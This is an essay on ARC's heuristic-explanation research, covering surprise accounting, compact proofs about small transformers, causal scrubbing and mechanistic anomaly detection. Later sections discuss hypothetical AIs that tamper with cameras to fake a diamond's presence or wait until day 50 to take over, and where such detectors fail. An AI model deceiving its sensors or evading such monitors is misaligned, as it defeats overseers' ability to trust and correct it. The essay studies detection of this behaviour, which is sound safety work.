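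A circuit that outputs 1 unless 30 intermediate bits are all 0 illustrates the third premise. Each bit is 1 half the time, and we know of no connection between the bits. If we presume they are independent, the circuit outputs 0 on about one in a billion inputs. An unnoticed connection between the bits could make this estimate wrong, but the argument still identifies the structure that matters. Replacing any bit with another balanced, unrelated one would leave the estimate unchanged, while cutting the number of bits to five would lower the share of 1s to about 97%. Christiano and colleagues take a similar view of twin primes. If there are infinitely many, they think the likely reason is the heuristic argument from the density of primes, and there may be no deeper fact to discover.

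Philosophers of science have a similar debate about whether a model must be true to explain something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation*, many now think it need not be. For example, a model of ocean waves may treat the ocean as infinitely deep. The traditional reply is that such a model explains only because it gets something right, in this case that the depth is above some threshold. By that standard, a heuristic argument that falsely assumed independence could still explain a fact if the real correlations were too small to matter, but it would explain little if it missed a large one.

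### Do proofs explain anything?

The first premise is more controversial. Christiano and colleagues describe it as a common intuition among mathematicians that lacks a clear philosophical basis. D'Alessandro's *Explanation in Mathematics* illustrates the intuition with two proofs that the first n odd numbers add up to n². One uses mathematical induction, which is deductive despite its name. The formula holds for n = 1, and if it holds for n, adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². The other proof arranges dots in a square. Nine dots make a 3 × 3 square, and seven more, placed along two sides and in the corner between them, make it 4 × 4.

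Both proofs make the result certain, but D'Alessandro finds that only the dot proof shows why the first n odd numbers add up to n². This supports the premise that explanation doesn't come from certainty. It also shows that a proof can be short without explaining much.

Even this example is disputed. Some philosophers hold that proofs by induction typically explain their results, but Marc Lange argues that they never do. He points out that an induction could equally well start at n = 5 and work both down and up. If both proofs were explanatory, the case n = 1 would help explain n = 5 and n = 5 would help explain n = 1, which is circular. Alan Baker replies that the proof starting at 5 has more separate parts and may therefore explain less. Since philosophers disagree about a two-line proof, intuition is a weak basis for a formal definition of explanation.

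Frans and Weber's account of explanatory proofs, which D'Alessandro also describes, is closer to ARC's idea. They find out what a theorem depends on by imagining changes to the situation it describes. Their example is a theorem about chords of a circle. The proof fails if two triangles no longer have the same shape, but tilting one of the chords makes no difference. We asked the same kind of question about replacing the calculation of *a*.

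Some philosophers reject the idea of mathematical explanation. Kuorikoski argues in *There Are No Mathematical Explanations* (2022) that if explanation rests on real dependence between things, there cannot be mathematical explanations. On this view, the difference between explanatory and other proofs is a matter of "formal understanding". Zelcer argues in *Against Mathematical Explanation* (2013) that "explanation", as philosophers have used the term, doesn't apply to mathematics as it does to science.

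This seems less of a problem for circuits and neural networks than for theorems, because we can rewire a circuit and see what happens but can't change whether 17 is prime. The objection still weakens the analogy with proofs. If a proof explains only because somebody understands it, the analogy gives no reason to think that an argument with billions of parameters, which nobody will read, explains anything. Christiano and colleagues claim only that a proof is more like an explanation than a sampling estimate is, and don't try to settle the debate.

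### Reasoning forward and backward

Christiano and colleagues base their distinction on an analogy with cause and effect. A circuit's definition implies facts about its structure, and these determine its outputs. A deductive estimator works from the definition to the structure to the outputs. An inductive estimator starts from observed outputs, infers that some structure must have produced them, and predicts that new outputs will be similar.

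For example, suppose we think there is a one-in-a-million chance that a circuit always outputs 1, and that it otherwise behaves like a coin flip. After seeing 30 outputs of 1 in a row, we can put the odds that it always outputs 1 at about 1,000 to 1 without looking at any of its gates.

The definition of a heuristic estimator allows arguments that gather evidence for a fact without explaining it. For example, an argument could consist of the circuit's outputs on 1,000 random inputs, and the estimator could return their average. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to narrow the class to deductive estimators.

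They show the difference with a sum of N terms in which someone has computed only k. If the estimator's default guess for each term is μ, a deductive estimator returns

Nμ + (f(x₁) − μ) + … + (f(xₖ) − μ).

Computing a term changes the total only by the difference between that term and the guess. The table shows this for 2²⁵⁶ terms and a default guess of 0.

| Computed terms | Deductive estimate | Inductive estimate |
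|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random terms, all equal to 7 | 7,000 | 7 × 2²⁵⁶, or about 8 × 10⁷⁷ |
| Another 1,000 random terms, also equal to 7 | 14,000 | Almost unchanged |
| Only 1,000 terms that someone picked because they equal 7 | 7,000 | About 7,000, since the other terms may be quite different |

The inductive estimate depends on how someone chose the terms and how many we have seen, while the deductive estimate depends only on the terms' values, because each term is part of the sum however we found it.

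In this example, the inductive estimate is surely the better one to bet on. Christiano and colleagues accept that realistic reasoning needs both inductive and deductive estimates. They would eventually stop betting on new twin primes if none appeared beyond some point, despite the heuristic argument. They study deductive estimation separately because researchers have done less to formalise it and it seems more likely to follow simple general rules.

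### Pseudorandom samples and obfuscated circuits

Sampling uses random numbers and proofs don't, but requiring estimators to be deterministic would not exclude sampling. Instead of random inputs, an estimator could run C on f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, where f is a fixed function whose outputs look random. Computer scientists strongly believe that some such functions give accurate estimates for every circuit. The estimator would always return the same number for the same circuit, but we would learn no more about why C outputs 1 than from ordinary sampling.

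Forbidding estimators to use particular inputs would rule out legitimate reasoning, such as lowering the estimated chance of a solution to a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ after checking the case a = 6 by hand. The important distinction is whether the estimator also treats that case as evidence about other cases.

Obfuscation gives another test. To obfuscate a circuit is to rewrite it so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can feasibly work out how. Sampling works just as well on the obfuscated version. Proving that it always outputs 1 is a different matter, as Christiano and colleagues show for a type of obfuscation that hides every difference between circuits with identical outputs:

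1. Take a circuit C that always outputs 1. Let C′ be the same, except that it outputs 0 if its input solves a certain puzzle.
2. Choose the puzzle so that there is a 50% chance that exactly one input solves it and a 50% chance that none does, and so that nobody can feasibly tell which is true.
3. If no input solves it, C and C′ have identical outputs, so nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart.
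4. If one input does solve it, nobody can tell that this is so. The obfuscated versions must therefore still look the same, although C′ now outputs 0 on one input.
5. An efficient method for proving that the obfuscated C always outputs 1 would tell the two apart, since there is no valid proof of this for C′. So no such method exists.

A deductive estimator would presumably do badly on the obfuscated circuit too, unless it were given an argument that revealed the hidden structure. Sampling succeeds there because it doesn't require knowing the structure. Obfuscation is therefore a useful check on whether a method relies on understanding a circuit, but it doesn't define a deductive estimator.

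Nobody has formally defined the distinction between deductive and inductive estimators. Christiano and colleagues use it only to choose test examples and guide their search for algorithms. The lack of a definition is a serious gap, because they also say that telling a real face from a tampered camera requires a deductive estimator. Under ARC's later performance standard, researchers can at least compare an estimate's accuracy with that of sampling, which doesn't require such a definition.

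### One fact with two explanations

Another difficulty is that a fact can have more than one sufficient explanation. Suppose a circuit outputs A OR B, where A is always 1 for one reason and B is always 1 for an unrelated reason. Each reason fully accounts for the output. Christiano and colleagues say the same could be true of twin primes. The original argument could still be a good explanation even if somebody found structure in the primes that guarantees infinitely many pairs for a different reason.

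Looking for explanations by imagining changes can fail when A and B are both 1 and either is enough to make the output 1. If we set A to 0, the output is still 1 because of B, and if we set B to 0, it is still 1 because of A. If we changed only one bit at a time, we might conclude that neither matters. Finding one explanation also doesn't rule out a second, so a particular output might occur for a reason that the known explanation leaves out.

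### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test explanations by making changes to a real network. It draws on ARC's work and also treats explanations as open to revision. A researcher first states which parts of the network matter and what information each one represents. For example, a hypothesis might be that activation A represents whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, and that activation B represents the same for the second number. The test then goes as follows:

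1. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Replace each activation that matters with its value on a random input that is equivalent according to the hypothesis. For A, (8, 0, 4) will do, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. For B it won't, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't.
3. Replace everything that supposedly doesn't matter with its value on any random input.
4. Make all these swaps at once, working back from the output, and compare the network's average performance with the original.

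If the hypothesis is right, performance should stay the same. Redwood Research tried this on a small network that checks whether the parentheses in a sequence are balanced. On a scale where 100% is the original performance and 0% is the result of shuffling the correct answers, a partial account of how the network does this scored 88%, and a more detailed account scored 72%. Redwood also tested an account of how a small language model continues repeated text. The standard version recovered 35% of the performance, and a version that let information flow along more paths recovered 86%. One of the researchers later wrote that he didn't really know what such percentages mean, and that these results led the group to abandon interpretability a few months later.

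Causal scrubbing measures how well a claim about the information in each part of a network holds up when the network runs on real data. A deductive estimate of the average output doesn't measure this, and could be accurate only because two errors cancel. But causal scrubbing takes its activations from actual runs, so it doesn't show how the weights produce them. Suppose someone claims that nothing about the input matters to the circuit that always outputs 1. The claim passes perfectly, because the output is still 1 when we swap in any other input. This doesn't show why the gates produce a 1, whereas a deductive estimate has to derive the output from the gates.

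The test can also favour an incomplete hypothesis. Some networks have parts that suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. These parts only do harm on inputs where the rule works, so a hypothesis that ignores these parts looks better than it should if the data contain only such inputs. Redwood Research suggest letting an opponent add to the hypothesis whatever detail changes the result most, much as a new argument can overturn a heuristic estimate.

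More data of the same kind won't help if two features always occur together in it, because causal scrubbing can't show which of them an activation represents. In the camera example, the trusted footage has a person in front of the camera whenever a face appears on screen, so an activation that represents the person would pass the same tests as one that represents only the face on screen. The two would differ once somebody tampered with the camera. A deductive estimator could in principle distinguish them, because it would work from the weights that compute each activation.

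## Measuring how good an explanation is

An exhaustive proof establishes with certainty that a boolean circuit always outputs 1, but it explains little. Christiano and colleagues accept it as a deductive explanation, though a bad one, because it is just as surprising as the fact it is meant to explain.

Suppose the circuit has eight input bits and therefore 256 possible inputs. If we presume that each output is an independent coin flip, the chance that all of them are 1 is 2⁻²⁵⁶. The exhaustive proof has 256 steps, one for each input, and gives no reason why any of them should come out as 1. It replaces one huge coincidence with 256 small ones, which are just as unlikely when taken together. With n input bits there are 2ⁿ of these small coincidences. (Christiano and colleagues write the original chance as 2⁻ⁿ, but for 2ⁿ coin flips it is 2 to the power −2ⁿ.)

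### Subtracting the length of the argument

A good explanation should reduce the total surprise, including our surprise that the explanation itself works. Christiano and colleagues tentatively score an argument π for a fact φ as

log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|,

where Ẽ(φ, π) is the estimated probability of φ given the argument, |π| is the argument's length, and a higher score is better. If we use logarithms to base 2 and count each step as one unit of length, having no argument scores −256 − 0 = −256 for the circuit. The exhaustive proof makes the fact certain but takes 256 steps, so it scores 0 − 256 = −256, which is no improvement. A proof with 20 steps would score −20. The formula resembles the Bayesian way of judging a hypothesis, which adds the logarithm of its prior probability to the logarithm of the probability it gives the data.

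Length is a crude measure because it counts every step as a coincidence. Multiplying two long numbers takes many steps, but once we have the numbers, no step could have come out differently. A single line can also contain an enormous coincidence, such as two apparently unrelated 100-bit numbers being equal. Christiano and colleagues considered this exact formula unreasonable, but thought a more sophisticated version might work.

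### Surprise accounting

In 2024 ARC proposed surprise accounting, which counts coincidences instead of steps. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so one fair coin landing heads is worth 1 bit and ten heads in a row are worth 10. The total for an explanation has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The first part counts the unexplained coincidences in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. The best explanation has the lowest sum of the two.

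ARC's example is a circuit with eight input bits. The top half feeds the bits in pairs into four AND or OR gates, whose outputs feed into two more gates and then into one. The bottom half has the same layout and uses the same eight bits. Any gate input may have a NOT in front of it, which swaps 0 and 1. A final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs 1 on all 256 possible inputs.

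| Structure pointed out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left in the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output could equally well be 0 or 1, so the behaviour has 256 bits of surprise. The rest of the table works as follows:

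1. The final gate could have been an AND, so noticing that it is an OR costs 1 bit. An OR gate outputs 1 on three quarters of random inputs, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits.
2. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Exactly one input of each pair has a NOT in the leftmost layer, while in later layers either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, including the two inputs of the final gate, so this pattern costs 15 bits. It makes the leftmost pairs exact opposites, with a correlation of −1.
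3. If two corresponding gates are of different types, their outputs remain opposites. If they are of the same type, the correlation disappears on average. Without knowing the types, we therefore halve the correlation at each layer, down to −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the chance of a 1 from 0.75 to 0.78125 and leaves 91.17 bits.
4. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This costs 7 bits for the seven pairs of gates. The bottom half now always gives the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always 1 and no surprise remains.

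The pattern of NOTs takes 15 bits to describe and at first saves only slightly more than that, but the last step depends on it. If someone noticed the pattern of ANDs and ORs before the pattern of NOTs, describing it would add 7 bits without making a 1 any more likely, and the total would rise to 114.25. A search that accepted only immediate improvements would reject this pattern, even though it is part of the best explanation. This could be a practical problem because ARC hoped to find explanations of neural networks by gradually adjusting the explanations' free parameters to reduce total surprise.

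We also need to know when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it in negated form and joining the halves with an OR, so any further structure would be accidental. More generally, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. For example, someone who drew random circuits until all 23 of these binary choices came out right would need about 2²³, or eight million, attempts. If the surprise matches the optimisation, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

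The best explanation in this example is also a proof, but the best explanation doesn't always have to be one. For a cryptographic hash function, ARC expects that no explanation will be better than treating the outputs as random. If a network has memorised a list of facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation unless another explanation has a lower total.

Developers rarely know that a behaviour holds on every input. They could start with a weaker claim that sampling supports, for example that the circuit outputs 1 at least 99% of the time. The 23-bit explanation is probably still the best one for this claim, and it also shows that the circuit always outputs 1.

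### Explaining the given model instead of choosing a simpler one

Scoring an explanation by its length in bits plus the bits it leaves unexplained is an old idea. The minimum description length principle compares models of a dataset by the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data using that model. The Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models, has a similar form.

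These methods select a model, whereas surprise accounting starts with a model and explains its behaviour. If we treat the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs as a dataset, minimum description length would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its input and always outputs 1. That circuit describes the data perfectly, but surprise accounting has to explain why the gates in ARC's circuit, which has two halves and 15 gates, produce the same outputs.

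### Compact proofs

ARC-supported work on compact proofs measures a proof's length and the strength of its conclusion separately. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and the transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy.

A transformer uses attention to control how much it draws on each part of its input. These models have a single attention head, which gives each of the four numbers a score and turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. The head gives larger numbers more attention and copies what it attends to into the output. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1.

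A proof in this setting consists of a computation on the model's weights and an argument that its result can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Almost all of the proof's length comes from running the computation, so Gross and colleagues measure length in arithmetic operations. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
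|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, almost 17 million. The cubic proof considers only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). For example, to show that the model is right about (10, 20, 50, 30), it checks sequences made from 50, 30 and 10 and those made from 50, 30 and 20. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right about all of these, it is also right about (10, 20, 50, 30). The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking even these combinations by assuming the worst case for different parts of the model separately.

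The last column measures how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the free parameters needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are right. The brute-force proof assumes no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer free parameters. Among proofs that simplified the attention scores to a single pattern, the accuracy bound was tighter for models that fitted the pattern better. In the clearest case, the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

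This is good evidence that understanding a model can shorten proofs about it, but a bound also depends on the prover's skill. For example, the averaging trick handles the average part of a quantity together with the other terms and assumes the worst only about small deviations from that average. It raises the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% without reducing the number of unexplained dimensions. The two measures also don't determine whether a 95.3% bound from 2²⁵ operations reflects more or less understanding than a 70.2% bound from 2²¹. Surprise accounting is meant to avoid this problem by measuring both parts in bits.

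Later work used compact proofs to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned competing explanations of networks trained on an algebraic task into proofs. A more complete explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a general way to score explanations of how a network's parts produce its behaviour.

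*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a tool that describes activations in several layers with one shared set of features. The proof incurs an error wherever several features affect the same neuron, and the paper uses the size of this error to measure how strongly features interact. The construction works in principle, but it is still far from producing a useful proof about a large network.

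### When small errors add up

Gross and colleagues could not make the proofs much shorter without losing most of the accuracy bound. The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices, and one pattern dominates the product. When they removed the main pattern from each matrix, what remained had very little structure, so they call it structureless noise. They didn't know how these remainders would combine, so their proofs had to assume the most harmful combination.

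Slides from the Topos Institute talk *Compact Proofs* (2024) show how much looser a bound becomes when the leftover matrices are bounded separately. Multiplying them all exactly gives a largest difference between two entries in the same row of about 1.8. Multiplying only some of them exactly gives a bound of about 5.7, and bounding each one separately gives about 97. The slides list exponential growth of the error with the number of layers as an open problem. If the worst-case error doubled at each layer, ten layers would multiply it by about 1,000.

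Noise rarely reaches its worst case. If a hundred errors of +1 or −1 have independent signs, which can be assumed in a heuristic argument, they typically add up to about 10 in either direction. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it can rule out correlations that make the errors add up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why noise doesn't build up across layers, and they suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic estimates of the typical case.

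Some real failures come from inputs where small effects all push in the same direction. *Using the probabilistic method to bound the performance of toy transformers* gives the example of a long sequence containing many 62s and a single 63. The 63 gets more attention than any one 62, but the 62s together can outweigh it and make the model answer 62. The post's approach is to find a simple test of how extreme a sequence is and use it to estimate how many such sequences there are. This would account for these failures without treating every input as extreme.

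### A heuristic estimate for the same kind of model

Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, wrote a heuristic explanation for a transformer with the same design. His model takes ten different numbers from 1 to 64, so it has about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs. He estimated the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer, using only the weights:

1. Fix the correct answer and the last number in the sequence. Calculate how the attention scores of the largest number and of a randomly chosen other number are distributed.
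2. Presume that the scores of different numbers are independent, and estimate how much attention each gets.
3. Average over the possible last numbers.
4. Add up the contributions to each output score, presuming that they are independent too.
5. Estimate the probability that the model gives to the correct answer in the same way, then average over all possible correct answers.

Wu stores each distribution as ten numbers, the averages of each tenth of its values. With a single number, the method would reduce to mean propagation.

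The independence assumptions are not exactly true. For example, step 4 doesn't account for the fact that the attention shares add up to 1, so if the largest number gets more, the others get less. On a heavily trained model, Wu's estimate was 0.99992 and the true value was 0.99990. That is close, but a guess of exactly 1 would have been off by only 0.0001.

The more informative test used 100 copies of the model, with random noise added to every weight. Wu's estimates were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high, and using more than ten numbers for each distribution lowered the estimates. He thought the method was "clearly doing something right", and he had not used its performance to decide how to modify it. ARC notes that the explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but comes much closer to the true accuracy. However, most of Wu's estimates for the noisy models seem to have been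 too high, which can't happen with a valid lower bound.

### Who sets the baseline?

Wu did not calculate the total surprise of his explanation. He reasoned that it should be no more than the logarithm of the number of models that training could have searched through, which he took to correspond roughly to the number of parameters, about 8,500 in his model. He strongly suspected that its surprise exceeded this limit. So the most detailed heuristic explanation of a trained transformer covered here gives good estimates, but may not count as a full explanation by ARC's standard.

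Even the 23 bits in the circuit example depend on a choice of baseline. Noticing the final OR takes 1 bit because ARC assumes every gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If XOR gates were equally likely too, it would take log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If we assumed from the start that the bottom half always negates the top half, most of the surprise would disappear without any explanation.

ARC calls such a set of alternatives a reference class. For now, whoever writes the explanation chooses it, and ARC has found no general rule for choosing one. ARC would like to allow explanations that combine several classes, or even use subjective ones that don't correspond to any exact probability distribution. This flexibility may be necessary for large networks, but it makes a coincidence easier to hide in the baseline. Two people could get different totals for the same explanation without either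 making an arithmetic mistake.

The surprise of an argument has no settled definition either. It could mean the length of its description, the information it provides or the computation it takes. Wu also found it hard to separate the argument from the estimator in his method, so he treated them as one object. This makes it unclear which choices should count toward the explanation's surprise.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* argues that a measure of an explanation's quality has to capture how important each part of a behaviour is to explain, and that nobody knows how to do this. A later reply says ARC's current plan no longer needs such a ranking, because it uses a family of estimators with different computing budgets.

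According to *AlgZoo* (January 2026), ARC still uses surprise accounting to decide whether it fully understands a model, but for practical purposes it looks at squared error. Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026) likewise recommends trying to match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computation. Neither measure applies directly to a single output. Wu's estimator has the same limitation, because it explains the average over all inputs and he did not know how to apply it to one input, which he would need for anomaly detection experiments.

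## When an explanation covers a particular output

Suppose a model often predicts a face on inputs that we trust, and we have an explanation of why. When the model predicts a face on a new input, we want to know whether the same explanation accounts for that prediction. If it doesn't, the new input is a mechanistic anomaly, meaning the model shows a familiar behaviour for a reason that doesn't explain it on trusted inputs.

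ARC writes the behaviour as E[f], the average of f over a trusted dataset D. Given a new input x*, we want to know how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on D, and how much comes from new ones.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual measurements. Xu gave Filan the example of a factory that measures every widget and discards those too far from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks instead at how the model handles an input. If a model has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than ever before, the input is unusual, but it isn't a mechanistic anomaly if the model adds them with the same algorithm. An input that looks ordinary can still be a mechanistic anomaly if the model processes it in a new way.

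### Testing one output

The small network with activations h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows what such a test could look like. As before, x₂ is +1 on every trusted input.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Output with h₂ fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1), trusted | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, +1), trusted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (+1, −1), new | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If we fix h₂ at 0, its average over the trusted inputs, we still get every trusted output right, but on the new input we get 0 instead of 2. The explanation that works for the trusted inputs therefore doesn't cover this output, even though 2 is a familiar value.

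The procedure for the camera example is the same:

1. Collect trusted inputs on which the model often predicts a face, and on which nobody tampered with the camera.
2. Explain from the weights why these predictions are common. In ARC's simplified example, the explanation relies on a neuron that represents a person in front of the camera.
3. For the new input, estimate the prediction using only the mechanisms in this explanation.
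4. If the estimate no longer includes a face, flag the input.

When somebody has tampered with the camera, that neuron is inactive, and the mechanisms from step 2 would lead to an image of an empty room. The model still predicts a face, so some other mechanism must be responsible.

Whether an explanation covers an output depends on how detailed the explanation is. In ARC's diamond version, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and the picture doesn't change. If the explanation is only that an object of the right shape reflects light, it covers the fake. A better explanation, that the light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that stays almost the same from frame to frame, doesn't cover the fake. ARC argues that it wouldn't cover even an atom-by-atom copy, because atoms normally stay in place when small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the swap is an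 enormous disturbance that happened to end in the same arrangement. ARC thinks that if a robber's action left the diamond appearing on camera entirely for the normal reason, the action could plausibly be defined as not stealing the diamond.

### Leaving out what the trusted data do not need

This simple test fails if the explanation already includes tampering. That can easily happen, because the model may assign tampering a small probability even on trusted inputs, and a complete explanation would then include it. ARC therefore proposes testing the new output against parts of the explanation as well as the whole.

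Suppose the model predicts a face on 100,000 trusted inputs, for four separate reasons.

| Reason for the predicted face | Trusted predictions |
|---|---|
| Person in plain view | 90,000 |
| Person behind glass | 9,940 |
| Person seen in a mirror | 50 |
| Tampered camera | 10 |

We don't know which reasons are bad, but we may be confident that bad reasons make up no more than a small share ε of the total. If ε is 0.1%, any selection of reasons that accounts for at least 99,900 of the predictions could be the complete set of good ones. ARC calls such a selection "plausibly good". The coverage of a new output x* is then

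coverage(x*) = the smallest share of the behaviour on x* that any plausibly good selection accounts for.

If the coverage is low, we flag the output. Here, a person in plain view and a person behind glass together account for 99,940 predictions, so this selection is plausibly good. It doesn't account for a face that comes from tampering, so we flag that face even though the full explanation covers it. We can't leave out the person behind glass, because the other three reasons account for only 90,060 predictions. Every plausibly good selection therefore covers a person behind glass, so we accept that prediction.

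ARC wants to apply the same rule to heuristic arguments, where the mechanisms interact and don't divide into separate cases. A "sub-explanation" would keep some mechanisms and ignore others, much as we ignored h₂ in the small network. ARC says that choosing a sub-explanation has to be like picking terms from a sum. If we could exclude individual inputs, we could always leave out the new one and still explain all of the trusted behaviour, so the test would flag every new input.

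### Four hard cases

The mirror is a rare but harmless mechanism. With ε at 0.1%, a selection can omit it, so the test flags a person seen in a mirror along with the tampered camera. Lowering ε to 0.02% fixes this, because a selection may then omit at most 20 predictions, enough to leave out tampering but not the mirror. No value of ε works if the harmless mechanism is rarer than tampering. ARC gives an extreme example in which a billion equally common mechanisms make objects appear stable and ε is one in a billion. A selection can then omit any one of these mechanisms, just as it can omit tampering. ARC considers such false alarms manageable and suggests either making ε smaller or asking the AI for plans that rely on the various mechanisms about as often as they occur in the trusted data.

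The test is less robust when the trusted data contain more tampering than we thought. If 200 of the 100,000 faces came from tampering and ε is still 0.1%, no plausibly good selection can leave tampering out, and the test accepts every tampered face. The method therefore needs trusted data that are almost clean, and it cannot check whether they are. Xu suggested to Filan that we could start with an AI whose weights are still random, since it can't carry out any coherent plan to deceive the sensors, and then ask whether a more capable AI gets its results for the same reasons. Xu said he didn't quite know how this should work.

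Two causes may also be present at once. Suppose a person and a tampered camera are each enough to make the model predict a face. Whether the explanation covers that prediction depends on which causes appeared in the trusted data.

| Cause of the face in trusted data | New input: person only | New input: tampering only | New input: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a person only | Accepted | Flagged | Accepted |
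| Always both together | Flagged | Flagged | Accepted |
| Each alone, half the time | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

In the first row, the test accepts an input with both causes because the person alone accounts for the face. That correctly answers the question we asked, but someone may still have tampered with the camera when the test accepts an output. In the second row, either cause alone accounts for all the trusted predictions, so we can leave out either one. The data don't show which cause is the good one, and the test rejects inputs where only one of them occurs, whichever it is.

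The most disputed case is an explanation so broad that no part of it separates tampering from normal operation. In the discussion below ARC's post, Ramana Kumar pointed out that a mechanistic explanation refers to the model's circuits, not to real diamonds. A model might represent something that resembles object permanence on all the trusted inputs but differs from our idea of it elsewhere. The same mechanism could then lead the model to predict a safe diamond after a theft. Christiano replied that it doesn't matter if some explanations cover both cases, as long as at least one covers the trusted data and not the theft. He could not construct a case where every explanation covered both, and asked for concrete examples.

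Kumar also called the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that "knows" the diamond is gone although the usual explanation still applies, and on ARC's account these two conditions seem to exclude each other. Christiano disagreed. He replied that we can look directly for a plausible model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors while no heuristic argument distinguishes this from normal operation, and that we can also run experiments once the definitions are precise. This is a fair answer, but the term "heuristic argument" still has no formal definition, and the experiments need one. Until it has one, the lack of a counterexample is weak evidence that the criterion works.

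### Telling new solutions from new tricks

Some harmful behaviour depends on a condition that never changes in training. Filan describes an AI that plans to take over on day 50. It checks each day whether day 50 has come, and behaves well until then. If training ends on day 40, it behaves perfectly throughout training. Xu answers that an explanation of this good behaviour has to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the check gives a different result, so the explanation no longer applies, and we could flag the change without knowing what the AI was about to do.

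But the same rule could set off an alarm on New Year's Day for an AI trained entirely before 2024. Xu thinks this is tolerable if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. We could list every mechanism that occurred in training, flag all others, and add those that turn out to be harmless. With a million trusted samples, he expects a false alarm rate of about one in a million.

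This is too optimistic if there are many rare mechanisms. A single mechanism that occurs once in a million inputs has a 37% chance of being absent from a million samples, and then a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on the next input. But if a million mechanisms each occur that often and together account for all the inputs, about 37% of new inputs will involve one we have never seen. Whether the list works depends on how finely we divide mechanisms, which nobody has defined.

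A harder problem arises if we want the AI to do something new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data, then building a wall to stop a robber is as unprecedented as tampering with the camera. Filan's example is a devil who will take the diamond unless the AI beats him at chess. Xu agreed that playing chess would probably count as a different mechanism. He said we want the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but it can be there for any reason.

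ARC proposes to separate the two with a second sensor. Suppose a diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, and that a camera and a weight sensor both detect it. Each sensor is on half the time. If they were independent, both would be on a quarter of the time, but in fact both are on half the time:

0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25.

The last term is the covariance between the sensors, which comes from the diamond. The earlier test required a sub-explanation to cover the trusted behaviour, and the new test also requires it to account for each sensor separately on the new input. Among the sub-explanations that meet both requirements, we look for one that doesn't account for both sensors being on together.

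In his interview with Filan, Xu illustrated this with five levers that cost $1 each to pull. A robber is coming, which never happened in training. The first three levers together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth and fifth only turn on the two sensors, one each.

| Levers pulled | Cost | Diamond safe? | Both sensors on? | Earlier test | Test with two sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
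| 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | Yes | Yes | Flagged | Accepted |
| 4 and 5 | $2 | No | Yes | Flagged | Flagged |

An AI that looks for the easiest way to turn on both sensors would choose levers 4 and 5. To account for each sensor, a sub-explanation must include each lever's effect. But it may leave out the correlation between the two effects, which played almost no part in the trusted data, and then it doesn't account for both sensors being on. With the wall, to account for either sensor, a sub-explanation must include the fact that the wall keeps the diamond in place. It must also include the correlation that the diamond causes between the sensors, because that correlation accounts for nearly all the trusted cases in which both are on. So every allowed sub-explanation covers both sensors being on.

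It seems absurd to accept that each sensor is on but not that both are. Xu conceded this but said he hoped the mechanisms would not force the estimator to draw even such obvious conclusions. That hope is in tension with the condition that an estimator should respect proofs, since one line of logic proves that both sensors are on if each is. The test can only work if we control which deductions the estimator receives.

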